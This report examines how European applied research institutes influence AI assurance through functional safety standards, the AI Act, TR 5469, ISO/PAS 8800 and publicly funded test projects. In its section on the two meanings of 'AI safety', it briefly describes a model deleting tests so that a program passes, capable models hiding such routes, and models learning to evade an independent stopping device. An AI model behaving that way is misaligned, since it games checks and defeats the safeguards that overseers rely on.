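# The role of European applied research institutes in shaping practical AI assurance

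## Applied institutes, functional safety and the European product rules

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements in its intended use. In Europe, much of this work has come from applied research institutes, which have a public mission and public base funding but also work under contract for industry and government. Several already worked on machinery, vehicles, measurement or industrial software. In those fields, a developer identifies what could hurt someone, builds in a protection, and then has to convince an outsider that it is good enough.

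The European Union has since passed a similar law, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. It sets rules for AI systems and models on the European market and leaves most of the technical detail to standards written by committees of outside experts. Institute researchers sit on some of those committees. Their participation is easy to document, but it is much harder to establish whether the institutes have changed the content of the law and the standards. The answer depends partly on how the institutes earn their money, what they mean by safety, and where European product law leaves decisions to experts.

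### The institutes and their funding

The largest of these organisations is Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a network of institutes that do research for companies and public bodies. A law dating from 1932 gives its Dutch counterpart, TNO, the task of using applied research to serve the public interest, by helping the government carry out its duties and companies innovate. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is a non-profit company with public and industrial partners.

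The three French bodies do quite different work. CEA-List is the digital technology institute of the CEA, the state's atomic and alternative energy research organisation, and has long worked on methods for proving that software behaves as specified. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, measures, tests and certifies products. IRT SystemX brings companies and academic laboratories together on shared projects, including Confiance.ai, a national programme with nearly fifty partners. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI*, a short statement of the institute's aims, says the value of AI depends less on the models than on whether people accept them and engineers can fit them into larger systems.

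Fraunhofer's financing model limits base funding to a third of the budget. The German federal and state governments provide this in a 90:10 ratio, and the institutes have to win the rest of their budget. According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, the total business volume in 2025 was €3.6 billion, of which €3.2 billion was contract research, and outside projects brought in 71.1% of the operating budget. Industry supplied 31.0%, German federal and state project grants 30.1%, and EU and other sources the remainder. Fraunhofer's "contract research" therefore includes a great deal of public money, for which institutes compete.

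TNO depends more heavily on state funding. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, gives a turnover of €831.3 million, of which €395.7 million came from the government and €435.6 million from the market. Ministries earmarked about €185 million of the government money for themes they chose. Of the market revenue, contract research accounted for €243 million, and joint projects and competitive grants for €166 million.

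Dependence on contracts can pull a research agenda towards the market in several ways. Most directly, clients pay for answers to their own questions. TNO says it tailors its contract research to the client's specific question while staying alert to whether the work still fits its mission. Fraunhofer considers the "pressure to acquire contracts" a strength because it fosters entrepreneurial thinking, and it uses the share of outside revenue as a performance indicator. A less visible influence is what TNO calls matching. Partners in joint projects do not cover the full cost, so TNO tops up the budget from its government funding, and a partner's choice of topic therefore directs some public money as well.

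Fraunhofer expects even its base-funded research to prepare solutions that industry and society will need within five to ten years. Manufacturers, including makers of cars, machinery and electrical equipment, account for 48% of its industrial revenue. An institute with this time horizon and these customers has an obvious reason to study how a carmaker could get a pedestrian detector approved, but less reason to study whether a future general-purpose model might deceive its developers, because hardly any of its customers would order that work.

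The accounts cannot confirm this argument about incentives, because they cover whole organisations in which AI assurance is a small activity. Ministries also pay for much of the research that looks like industrial work from outside. Engineers who have spent a career on braking systems might choose the same problems without a contract. LNE has a different incentive, since it earns fees from tests and certificates and stands to gain from rules that require more of them.

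### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety. Its introductory guide to the standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health (IEC, 2004). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to inputs.

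In IEC's worked example, a machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which the operator lifts for cleaning. The hazard is that the operator could touch the moving blade. A hazard analysis determines the safety function, which is what the protection must do to prevent this. When the cover has risen by 5 mm, the control system must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second.

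How reliable the function has to be is a separate matter, which a risk assessment settles. A failure might cost the operator a hand or leave a bruise. Operators might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure call for a higher safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that set how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. IEC gives the blade's stopping function SIL 2. For functions in frequent or continuous use, IEC 61508 ties the levels to these failure rates:

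| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as an average, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | one in about 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,400 years |

The level applies to the whole chain in a particular environment, from the switch on the cover through the circuit to the motor and the brake, so a good switch does not make up for a weak brake. If one control system performs several safety functions and the designers have not kept them sufficiently independent, the entire system must meet the strictest level among them.

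Engineers cannot confirm rates this low by watching the machine run. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). A tester who wants 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 machine-years. Engineers instead build the case from component failure data and add circuits that check themselves. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes a typical design in which a secondary switch-off takes over when the self-check finds a fault, and notes that even this design has only a certain probability of working when needed. Software does not wear out but can be wrong from the start, so the standard prescribes methods for specifying, coding and reviewing it that become more rigorous as the level rises.

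The last element is independent assessment, in which someone who did not design the system judges whether the evidence supports the claimed level. The higher the stakes, the more independent the assessor must be, from another person in the same company to a separate organisation. A third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, adds requirements on levels of independence for assurance activities, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

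Now suppose the manufacturer removes the cover and installs a camera, with a neural network that recognises people and triggers the brake. The hazard has not changed, and the blade still has to stop in time. But the first link in the chain is now software whose rules no engineer wrote, and machine learning of this kind is difficult to fit to any SIL. Much of the institutes' work on AI starts from that difficulty.

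### From a safe machine to a lawful one

Newcomers easily confuse testing, certification and accreditation. Testing establishes a fact by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might lift a machine's cover two hundred times and measure how long its blade takes to stop. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or person meets specified requirements, usually based on tests and documents. Accreditation is confirmation by a national body, such as DAkkS in Germany or COFRAC in France, that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a defined kind of work.

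Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Manufacturers can often carry it out themselves, but for some products they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to do outside assessments under a particular law. A voluntary certificate may help as evidence in this procedure but does not replace it, so a company can hold an AI certificate for a system that it cannot lawfully sell.

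The legal requirements are usually short. European legislators once tried to write technical specifications into the laws, but changed course in 1985 with the New Approach. As the European Commission explained in a reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, laws since then have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that recognised standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

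Citation creates a presumption of conformity: if manufacturers follow the cited standard, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its answers to common questions about AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because a public authority that doubts the product has to disprove conformity. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but a manufacturer that prefers a different approach must show from scratch that the approach satisfies the law, and few companies will take on that expense without a strong reason.

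For the blade, machinery law sets a general duty to build a machine that does not injure people, and standards specify how. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from Germany's accident insurers, takes machine builders from the essential requirements through a risk assessment to a required "performance level", rated from a to e on a scale the machinery sector uses alongside SILs. It then shows how to reach each level with example circuits drawn down to single components, and very little of this guidance is in the law.

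This division of labour gives technical experts real power, which the European Commission has limited means to check. Its officials attend the committee meetings as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft. The Commission calls standardisation private, market-driven and consensus-based, and considers that it cannot interfere in technical content as long as the drafting follows EU procedure and the result matches the law. It can refuse to cite a standard that falls short, and the European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation.

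JTC 21, a joint technical committee that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards for AI. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and conformity assessment. Where the law requires little more than an "appropriate" level of accuracy or robustness, the people who write the standard decide in practice what evidence a company has to produce. If the institutes have shaped European AI rules, the drafting of these standards is one of the more likely places to find their influence.

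### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on the risk of their use, and another for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's 2021 proposal took a product-law approach to systems. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

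The Act's rules for AI systems ban some practices, such as certain forms of manipulation, and place the most extensive requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a product that is already regulated by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, and that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

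Providers of most high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III assess their own systems, and only biometric systems may need outside assessment by a notified body. For high-risk AI in products, the assessment procedure in the existing sectoral law applies. Where that law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, including high-risk AI in the product does not remove that option.

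Different rules apply to general-purpose models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code does not give a presumption of conformity.

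The timetable changed in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June; the regulation bears the date 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. The main dates are now these:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
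| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; notified bodies; governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The original dates were August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. The European Union gave the late standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements. This suggests that the Act depends heavily on its standards. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of them, on quality management.

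Two other amendments directly affect the institutes' field. One rewrote the definition of a safety component, so that a component now performs a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. This brings the legal term close to the IEC's. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not perform a safety function just because it is part of a regulated machine, but a component whose failure endangers people still falls within the definition.

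The other amendment removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The blade with the camera will therefore fall under machinery law. Until that law has its own AI standards, the blade's manufacturer can use the harmonised standards written for the AI Act and benefit from the presumption of conformity, so JTC 21's work still matters to machine builders.

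### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Engineers at these institutes consider an AI system safe when the product containing it is free of unacceptable risk in a defined use. The camera above the blade is safe if it detects approaching people reliably enough in the lighting, clothing and postures that occur in that workshop. If the machine is moved to a dusty sawmill, engineers have to assess its safety again. IEC states that no one can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. By that standard, it makes little sense to ask whether a neural network is safe on its own. The AI Act's high-risk track takes much the same approach, but it also protects fundamental rights, which IEC's definition of harm does not cover.

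At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and in the academic groups close to them, "AI safety" often means instead that a capable model does not act against human intentions. Researchers call the underlying problem alignment. For example, a model assigned to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. It has pursued a goal competently and without malfunctioning, but the goal was not quite the one its developers had in mind. The concern grows with the model's abilities, because a more capable system can find more such routes and may be better at hiding them. A general-purpose model also has no single defined use for which an engineer could list the hazards in advance.

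The two meanings overlap in places. IEC's list of causes of dangerous failure begins with incorrect specifications, a problem an alignment researcher would recognise. But the remedies differ. A functional safety engineer corrects the specification, limits the use and adds an independent device that stops the machine regardless of the software's output. Alignment researchers have to consider models that work in thousands of settings at once and might learn to get around such a device.

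## Theory: fitting machine learning into functional safety

If the manufacturer replaces the switch on the blade's cover with a camera and a neural network, it needs different evidence. Engineers can list the ways a switch fails and look up how often each happens, but they can do neither for a network that has learned from pictures to recognise people.

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, found no usable information on AI in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. They explained this in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, describes the problems in detail and presents possible methods, but sets no requirements. The Bureau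 of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged, and DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists a German edition published in July 2025.

### What changes when software learns from data

For conventional safety software, engineers write down what the program must do, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to specific lines of code and tests. Developers of a neural network instead choose a set of training pictures and a loss function, the formula that scores the network's mistakes while it learns. According to TR 5469, this choice replaces a formal specification. The developers may write "detect a kneeling person in dark clothing" as a requirement, but no identifiable part of the finished network corresponds to it.

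With machine learning, the protections against different hazards are also no longer separate. In a conventional design, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test without touching the others. If the camera misses gloved hands, developers might add a thousand pictures of gloves and retrain the network. The new network may be worse at detecting bare hands, so every earlier test result is in doubt. Tests also cover less of the problem. A tester of ordinary software can check that every branch of the program has run at least once, and the branches correspond roughly to parts of the problem. Most learned models lack that correspondence, and many established test methods work poorly on them or do not work at all.

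A network that overlooks someone also fails differently from a worn switch. ISO/IEC define a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and that only a change to the design, manufacture or procedures can remove. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input. If it misses a man in a grey coat against a grey wall, it will miss him whenever that scene recurs, and so will every copy the manufacturer has sold. Chance mainly affects which scenes occur in a workshop. An error rate therefore describes a network in a particular workshop, and the manufacturer cannot simply assume that it holds in a sawmill.

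The methods that IEC 61508 prescribes against systematic software failures assume a specification and a program that a person can read. Machine learning fits neither of the two established approaches, because its failures do not follow the statistics of wear and its logic is too complex to inspect. TR 5469 describes extending statistical reasoning to machine learning as relatively novel.

Operating conditions also change after testing. In data drift, the inputs change, for example because the light differs with the season or a technician fits a new sensor with a different voltage. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, if a model judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine and the owner then speeds the machine up, the old distance is too short. Retraining can correct for drift, but each update is a safety-relevant change that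 needs its own assessment.

TR 5469 describes how a camera system rewarded for detecting people might follow them with its sensors and miss something critical elsewhere, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about. It suggests engineering remedies, such as an independent system that checks whether the first one has really earned its reward.

### From missed frames to dangerous failures

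The blade's stopping function needs SIL 2, which in continuous operation allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the detector misses a person in one frame out of 1,000. At 10 frames a second it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so with someone constantly in view it would miss them in 36 of those frames. Naively counting each miss as a dangerous failure gives a rate 36 million times the upper limit for SIL 2.

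However, a single missed frame does not injure anyone. A fairer calculation could assume that an operator approaches the blade ten times an hour, and that the design leaves half a second, or five frames, to notice the approach before it is too late to brake. A dangerous failure is then five misses in a row. To keep the rate of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour, fewer than one in ten million approaches may end that way.

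The benefit of tracking a person over several frames depends on how correlated the misses are. If they are independent, the chance of five in a row is (1/1,000)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵ per approach, which is far better than SIL 4 requires. No competent assessor would accept this figure, because five frames taken within half a second show almost the same scene, and the glare that hid the operator in one frame probably hides him in the next. If each miss makes another miss 90% likely, the chance becomes 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.00066 per approach, which means one dangerous failure roughly every 150 hours. With the same detector and test score, changing the assumption about correlation moves the result by almost twelve orders of magnitude.

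A second network can catch some of the approaches that the first one misses. Let p be the probability that one network misses an approach, and β the fraction of its misses that come from causes common to both networks. The probability that both miss is then about βp + (1−β)²p². With p at 0.00066, even two independent networks fall short of SIL 2. If a tenth of the misses come from common causes, the first term is much larger than the second, and adding the second network reduces the failure rate only tenfold.

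The remaining option is a conventional monitor, such as a light curtain that stops the machine when something interrupts its beams. It can bring the system within SIL 2, provided it works when the network fails. Both fail if an operator reaches in from a side that neither covers.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One network, five frames | Misses are independent | 10⁻¹⁴ |
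| One network, five frames | Each miss makes the next 90% likely | 6.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Two networks | No misses in common | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two networks | 10% of misses in common | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Network and conventional monitor | Monitor fails in 1 of 10,000 approaches, whatever the network does | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Network and conventional monitor | Monitor fails in 1% of the approaches that the network misses | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

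The last five rows all use the pessimistic figure for a single network. Even a good rate would not be enough to meet the SIL, since IEC 61508 also prescribes how engineers must develop the system. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If a machine brakes whenever a single frame seems to show a person, one false detection per 1,000 frames would stop it needlessly up to 36 times an hour, and operators who lose patience with a machine tend to bypass its guards. Requiring the system to detect a person in several frames before braking prevents most of these stops but uses up part of the half second.

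Proving such a rate by testing is harder still. The network needs three million failure-free hours, like any other component at this level, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The manufacturer could finish in about four months by dividing the three million hours among 1,000 machines, but all of them would have to run the same network in workshops typical of its later use, and testing would have to start again if the network were retrained. Recorded scenes help less than they appear to, because at ten approaches an hour the test requires 30 million separate approaches, and five frames of the same approach do not count as five approaches.

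Testing alone cannot establish that a learned component is safe, so much of the assurance has to come from the architecture. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft TR 5469, groups the options into a conventional back-up, supervision within fixed limits, and redundancy among learned components. For redundancy, TR 5469 recommends diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Different sensors probably help the most, because two teams with separate pictures can still train networks that both fail in poor light. If a supervisor's limits are tight, the network behaves just like the limiter, and the manufacturer gains nothing from using AI. Monitors that rely on the network's own confidence are also risky, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

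### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can perform the safety function itself, as when the network triggers the brake in the blade example. A conventional safety function can guard a machine that AI controls, as the light curtain does in the same example. Engineers can also use AI as a tool to design and develop a safety function. The document then grades each use by how directly the AI can affect safety.

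| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network triggers the brake |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | The network tells a technician that the lens is dirty |
| B1 | In development only, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the logic that will trigger the brake |
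| B2 | In development only, for a function that cannot | A tool generates the logic of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The network warns people away, so the brake has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because designers have isolated it | The network counts finished pieces on a separate computer |

A separate scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can assure it by adding requirements and methods. For Class III, no set of properties and methods is yet known to reduce the risk enough. One component can contain technology from several classes. The program libraries underneath a neural network are ordinary software and belong to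 Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

A manufacturer's options depend on both scales. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class, and the AI may continue learning during operation. At all other levels, it must finish learning before use. Class II technology at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to work out from the later chapters. Class III technology has no recognised route at those levels. A manufacturer who wants to use a neural network soon therefore has good reason to keep it out of the safety function and put a conventional guard around it.

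For Class II, developers work through data collection, training and operation. At each stage they name the properties they want, such as robustness, then identify methods that could demonstrate them, and finally set a threshold for acceptance. They have to fit these thresholds into an overall argument about acceptable risk. The procedure is reasonable, but it does not settle the hardest question, which is how much evidence is enough for SIL 2. TR 5469 does not assign SILs to usage levels or classes.

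KAN published a sharper criticism by Steimers and Bömer while the document was still a draft. They pointed out that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. A network that triggers a blade's brake gets level A1 whether the blade could cut off a hand or only scratch a finger. They also found the technology classes close to circular, since a technology's class depends on whether it fits the existing standards, and the document was written because those standards don't cover AI. The features of the technology itself play no part. They preferred to base classification on the chapter about properties such as transparency and the complexity of the environment. Criticism continued after publication. *No safe AI standardization in sight at present* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper on TR 5469, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

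### From description to requirements: TS 22440

The successor to TR 5469 is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification can set requirements, although it ranks below a full international standard. According to DIN's project entry for part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, that part covers the same three relations as TR 5469 and sets requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. Engineers are meant to use it with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. The series would be most useful at Class II, where an assessor could check a manufacturer's evidence against a common text instead of requirements the manufacturer had chosen.

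According to ISO/IEC's proposal for part 2, the joint working group brings together the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI and IEC's functional safety subcommittee. This matters because the two groups use the same words differently. In machine learning, for example, "validation" means checking during training whether the model has stopped improving, while for a safety engineer it is part of showing that the finished system is fit for use.

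Progress on ISO/IEC TS 22440 has been slow. ISO/IEC registered the project for part 1 in May 2024, and its project record shows that the comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. The series was still a draft in June 2026, when a voting member of the working group warned in Reynolds & Moore's webinar *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026) that the content could change.

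Manufacturers want the rules partly for their own protection. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, discussed this in a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He expected that after an accident today, people would ask why he had risked using AI. At some point, he might instead have to explain why he had not used it, if it would have prevented the accident. He thought developers who feed data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour" should have to show requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept works.

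### Insufficient performance without a fault

A camera can miss a person even when none of its parts has failed. The car industry met this problem early because driver assistance depends on cameras and radar, and it now covers different safety problems in separate documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, explains the division. ISO 26262, the car industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, covers faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, typically as when low sun blinds a camera.

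ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use, for instance by switching it off in heavy rain. They search for unknown ones through simulation and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An annex discusses the implications for machine learning. This framework suits a learned component better than a SIL does, because developers can find and limit the network's weaknesses without having to locate a defective part.

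ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that there is no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular techniques such as deep neural networks. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers following its process begin with the safety argument and safety requirements and only then turn to data and training. They derive the requirements from the intended function, the range of possible inputs, the safety analyses and any insufficiencies that have appeared in operation. If the network cannot meet a requirement, they change the surrounding system, for example by lowering the top speed or adding a radar.

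ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a driver stands by to take over. The same problem arose with the blade, where converting 10⁻⁶ failures an hour into a tolerable number of missed frames took a chain of assumptions about approaches, braking time and correlation. The paper also found that its statistical methods applied largely regardless of the technology, with some extra care for machine learning. If this is right, much of the difficulty comes from the open road and would remain even if engineers had written every rule by hand.

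Working examples are still to come. In June 2026 ISO began a project on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

### An assurance case for the camera

All these documents lead to an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. The top claim for the blade might be that the camera-based stopping function is acceptably safe on this type of machine, in indoor workshops with specified lighting. A simplified version of the argument beneath it could look like this:

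| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the blade in time prevents the injury | Hazard analysis; measured braking times | The blade can also throw out fragments |
| The machine runs only in the specified conditions | Mounting instructions; a light sensor that blocks the start | An owner moves the machine or repaints the wall |
| The data cover those conditions | A list linking each hazardous scenario to pictures; independent checks of the labels | Nobody photographed an operator who had fallen |
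| The network misses few enough approaches | Results on separate test data, with confidence intervals | Test scenes are easier than real ones |
| The monitor catches the rest | Tests with deliberate faults; analysis of common causes | Both devices have the same blind spot |
| All this remains true in use | Field records; incident reports; controlled updates | Operators do not report near misses |

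The claims depend on one another, so a good test result means little if the data omit a posture that operators often adopt. TR 5469 breaks the claim about data down further. Developers should check whether every dangerous scenario from the hazard analysis appears in the data, whether the data include all reasonable variations of each scenario, whether there are enough varied examples, and whether the network's output stays stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant. The number of examples should depend on how much the function has to reduce the risk. Test data must also be independent of the training data, which may mean having a separate team or organisation carry out the tests.

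The thresholds then need a justification that has nothing to do with AI. Britain usually requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A French criterion requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The blade's manufacturer would find the French criterion demanding, because the old switch worked very well.

Safety engineers have published complete arguments of this type. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) cites one by Markus Borg and colleagues for the machine learning component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. Frontier labs have since adopted safety cases for general-purpose models, where the top claim is much harder to define.

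### Can a well-ordered argument hide a hazard?

An assurance case covers only the hazards that its writers thought of. If they overlooked one, the document can mislead even when the rest of it is in perfect order, and its thoroughness may discourage readers from looking further. This has happened with conventional technology. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before the accident, had missed the danger and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Machine learning makes this problem worse because a network can fail on scenes that no person would consider difficult.

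Safety engineers respond in part by searching for unknown dangerous scenarios. TR 5469 recommends real-world tests expressly to remedy an incomplete hazard analysis, and the search for unknown scenarios is central to ISO 21448. This approach is sound, but the same arithmetic as before limits it. After 10,000 hours of operation without a new type of dangerous scene, a tester can be 95% confident only that such scenes occur less than once in about 3,300 hours, while SIL 2 concerns events at least 300 times rarer.

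Another reply is to build protection that works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the failure. The light curtain stops the blade whether the network missed the hand because of glare, a grey coat or something nobody has imagined. This is a strong answer for machinery, where the hazard is well known even though the reasons the network might fail are not. The protection also needs a safe state, which for a blade is standing still. The reply is weaker for cars, because stopping abruptly on a motorway creates another hazard. Developers can instead add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but TR 5469 cautions that simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input is as complex as an image.

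Another proposal is to keep revising the safety case after approval. *ARC-2* (2026) cites work on "dynamic safety cases", which links a case's claims to operational data so that engineers can update the case when an assumption fails. This works well for drift but may come too late for an unknown hazard, since the first sign could be an injury.

None of these replies removes the objection. The reason to write the argument down is that outsiders can then challenge claims such as "the test scenes resemble the real workshops", which a bare accuracy figure leaves unstated. How much this helps depends on whether the assessor has the time, expertise and independence to challenge such claims.

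### The institutes' part in these documents

ISO and IEC do not print authors' names on their documents. They credit TR 5469 to their AI subcommittee, which, according to Egawa and Mariani, worked in liaison with a task force of the group that maintains IEC 61508. Institute researchers are easier to trace through the references. TR 5469 recommends "uncertainty wrappers", components that estimate how far each of a model's outputs can be trusted, and cites a paper by Michael Kläs, Rasmus Adler and three colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, the institute for experimental software engineering. This is direct evidence that an institute's method reached an international document, but the advice is optional and takes up one sentence in a text with 159 references. TR 5469 cites a guideline from Japan's national institute AIST more often, as a source on both drift and security threats.

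Simon Burton, formerly of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS), contributed to the theory of assurance cases for cars. His papers include "Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving", with Lydia Gauerhof and Christian Heinzemann, and "Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning", with Benjamin Herd. Researchers still cite both, and *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), for instance, cites the second. Burton wrote the first while at Bosch, so not all of his ideas on the subject came from his work at Fraunhofer.

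His role in ISO/PAS 8800 is harder to document. ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles* (2024), lists the responsible working group, ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 14, but no convenor or editor. Confirmation that he led the group would show that an institute researcher was involved at the highest level. Identifying which parts of the text he changed would still require drafts, comments or other members' recollections.

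## Experiments: what the publicly funded consortia tested

The safety argument for the blade's camera depends on facts that no standard can supply, such as how often the network misses someone and whether it tends to miss several times in a row. From 2019 onwards, the German and French governments and the EU's aviation safety agency paid consortia of manufacturers and research institutes to look for ways to establish such facts. The large projects have ended, but companies still use some of their tools.

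### Pedestrians, trains and aircraft

Germany's KI-Absicherung project, funded by the federal economics ministry, ran from 2019 to 2022. It aimed to develop methods and measures for assuring AI-based perception in automated driving. Volkswagen led the consortium, with the Fraunhofer institute IAIS as deputy lead. They tested a neural network that detects pedestrians in images from a car's camera.

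The partners worked largely with computer-generated street scenes. The software that draws a pedestrian also records exactly where the pedestrian is, so the labels contain no human errors. Engineers can also repeat a scene with a darker coat or a lower sun. However, a detector that does well on these scenes may still do badly on real pedestrians.

Much of the research tested whether a particular kind of evidence belongs in an assurance case. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) examines neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that become active at least once during testing. The measure is modelled on branch coverage in ordinary software testing. If it worked, testers could use it to tell when they had tested enough. However, earlier studies cited in the paper had found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and one warned that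 such criteria could be misleading.

A doctoral thesis from the project, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), examines whether a detector's stated confidence matches its success rate. Nine in ten of the detections marked 90% certain should be correct. Its author worked at Ruhr West University of Applied Sciences with two automotive companies, Elektronische Fahrwerksysteme and Visteon. Papers from the project continued to appear long after it ended, including *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025). The way a detector is scored affects safety because an average can give the same weight to a distant figure on the pavement as to a child three metres ahead.

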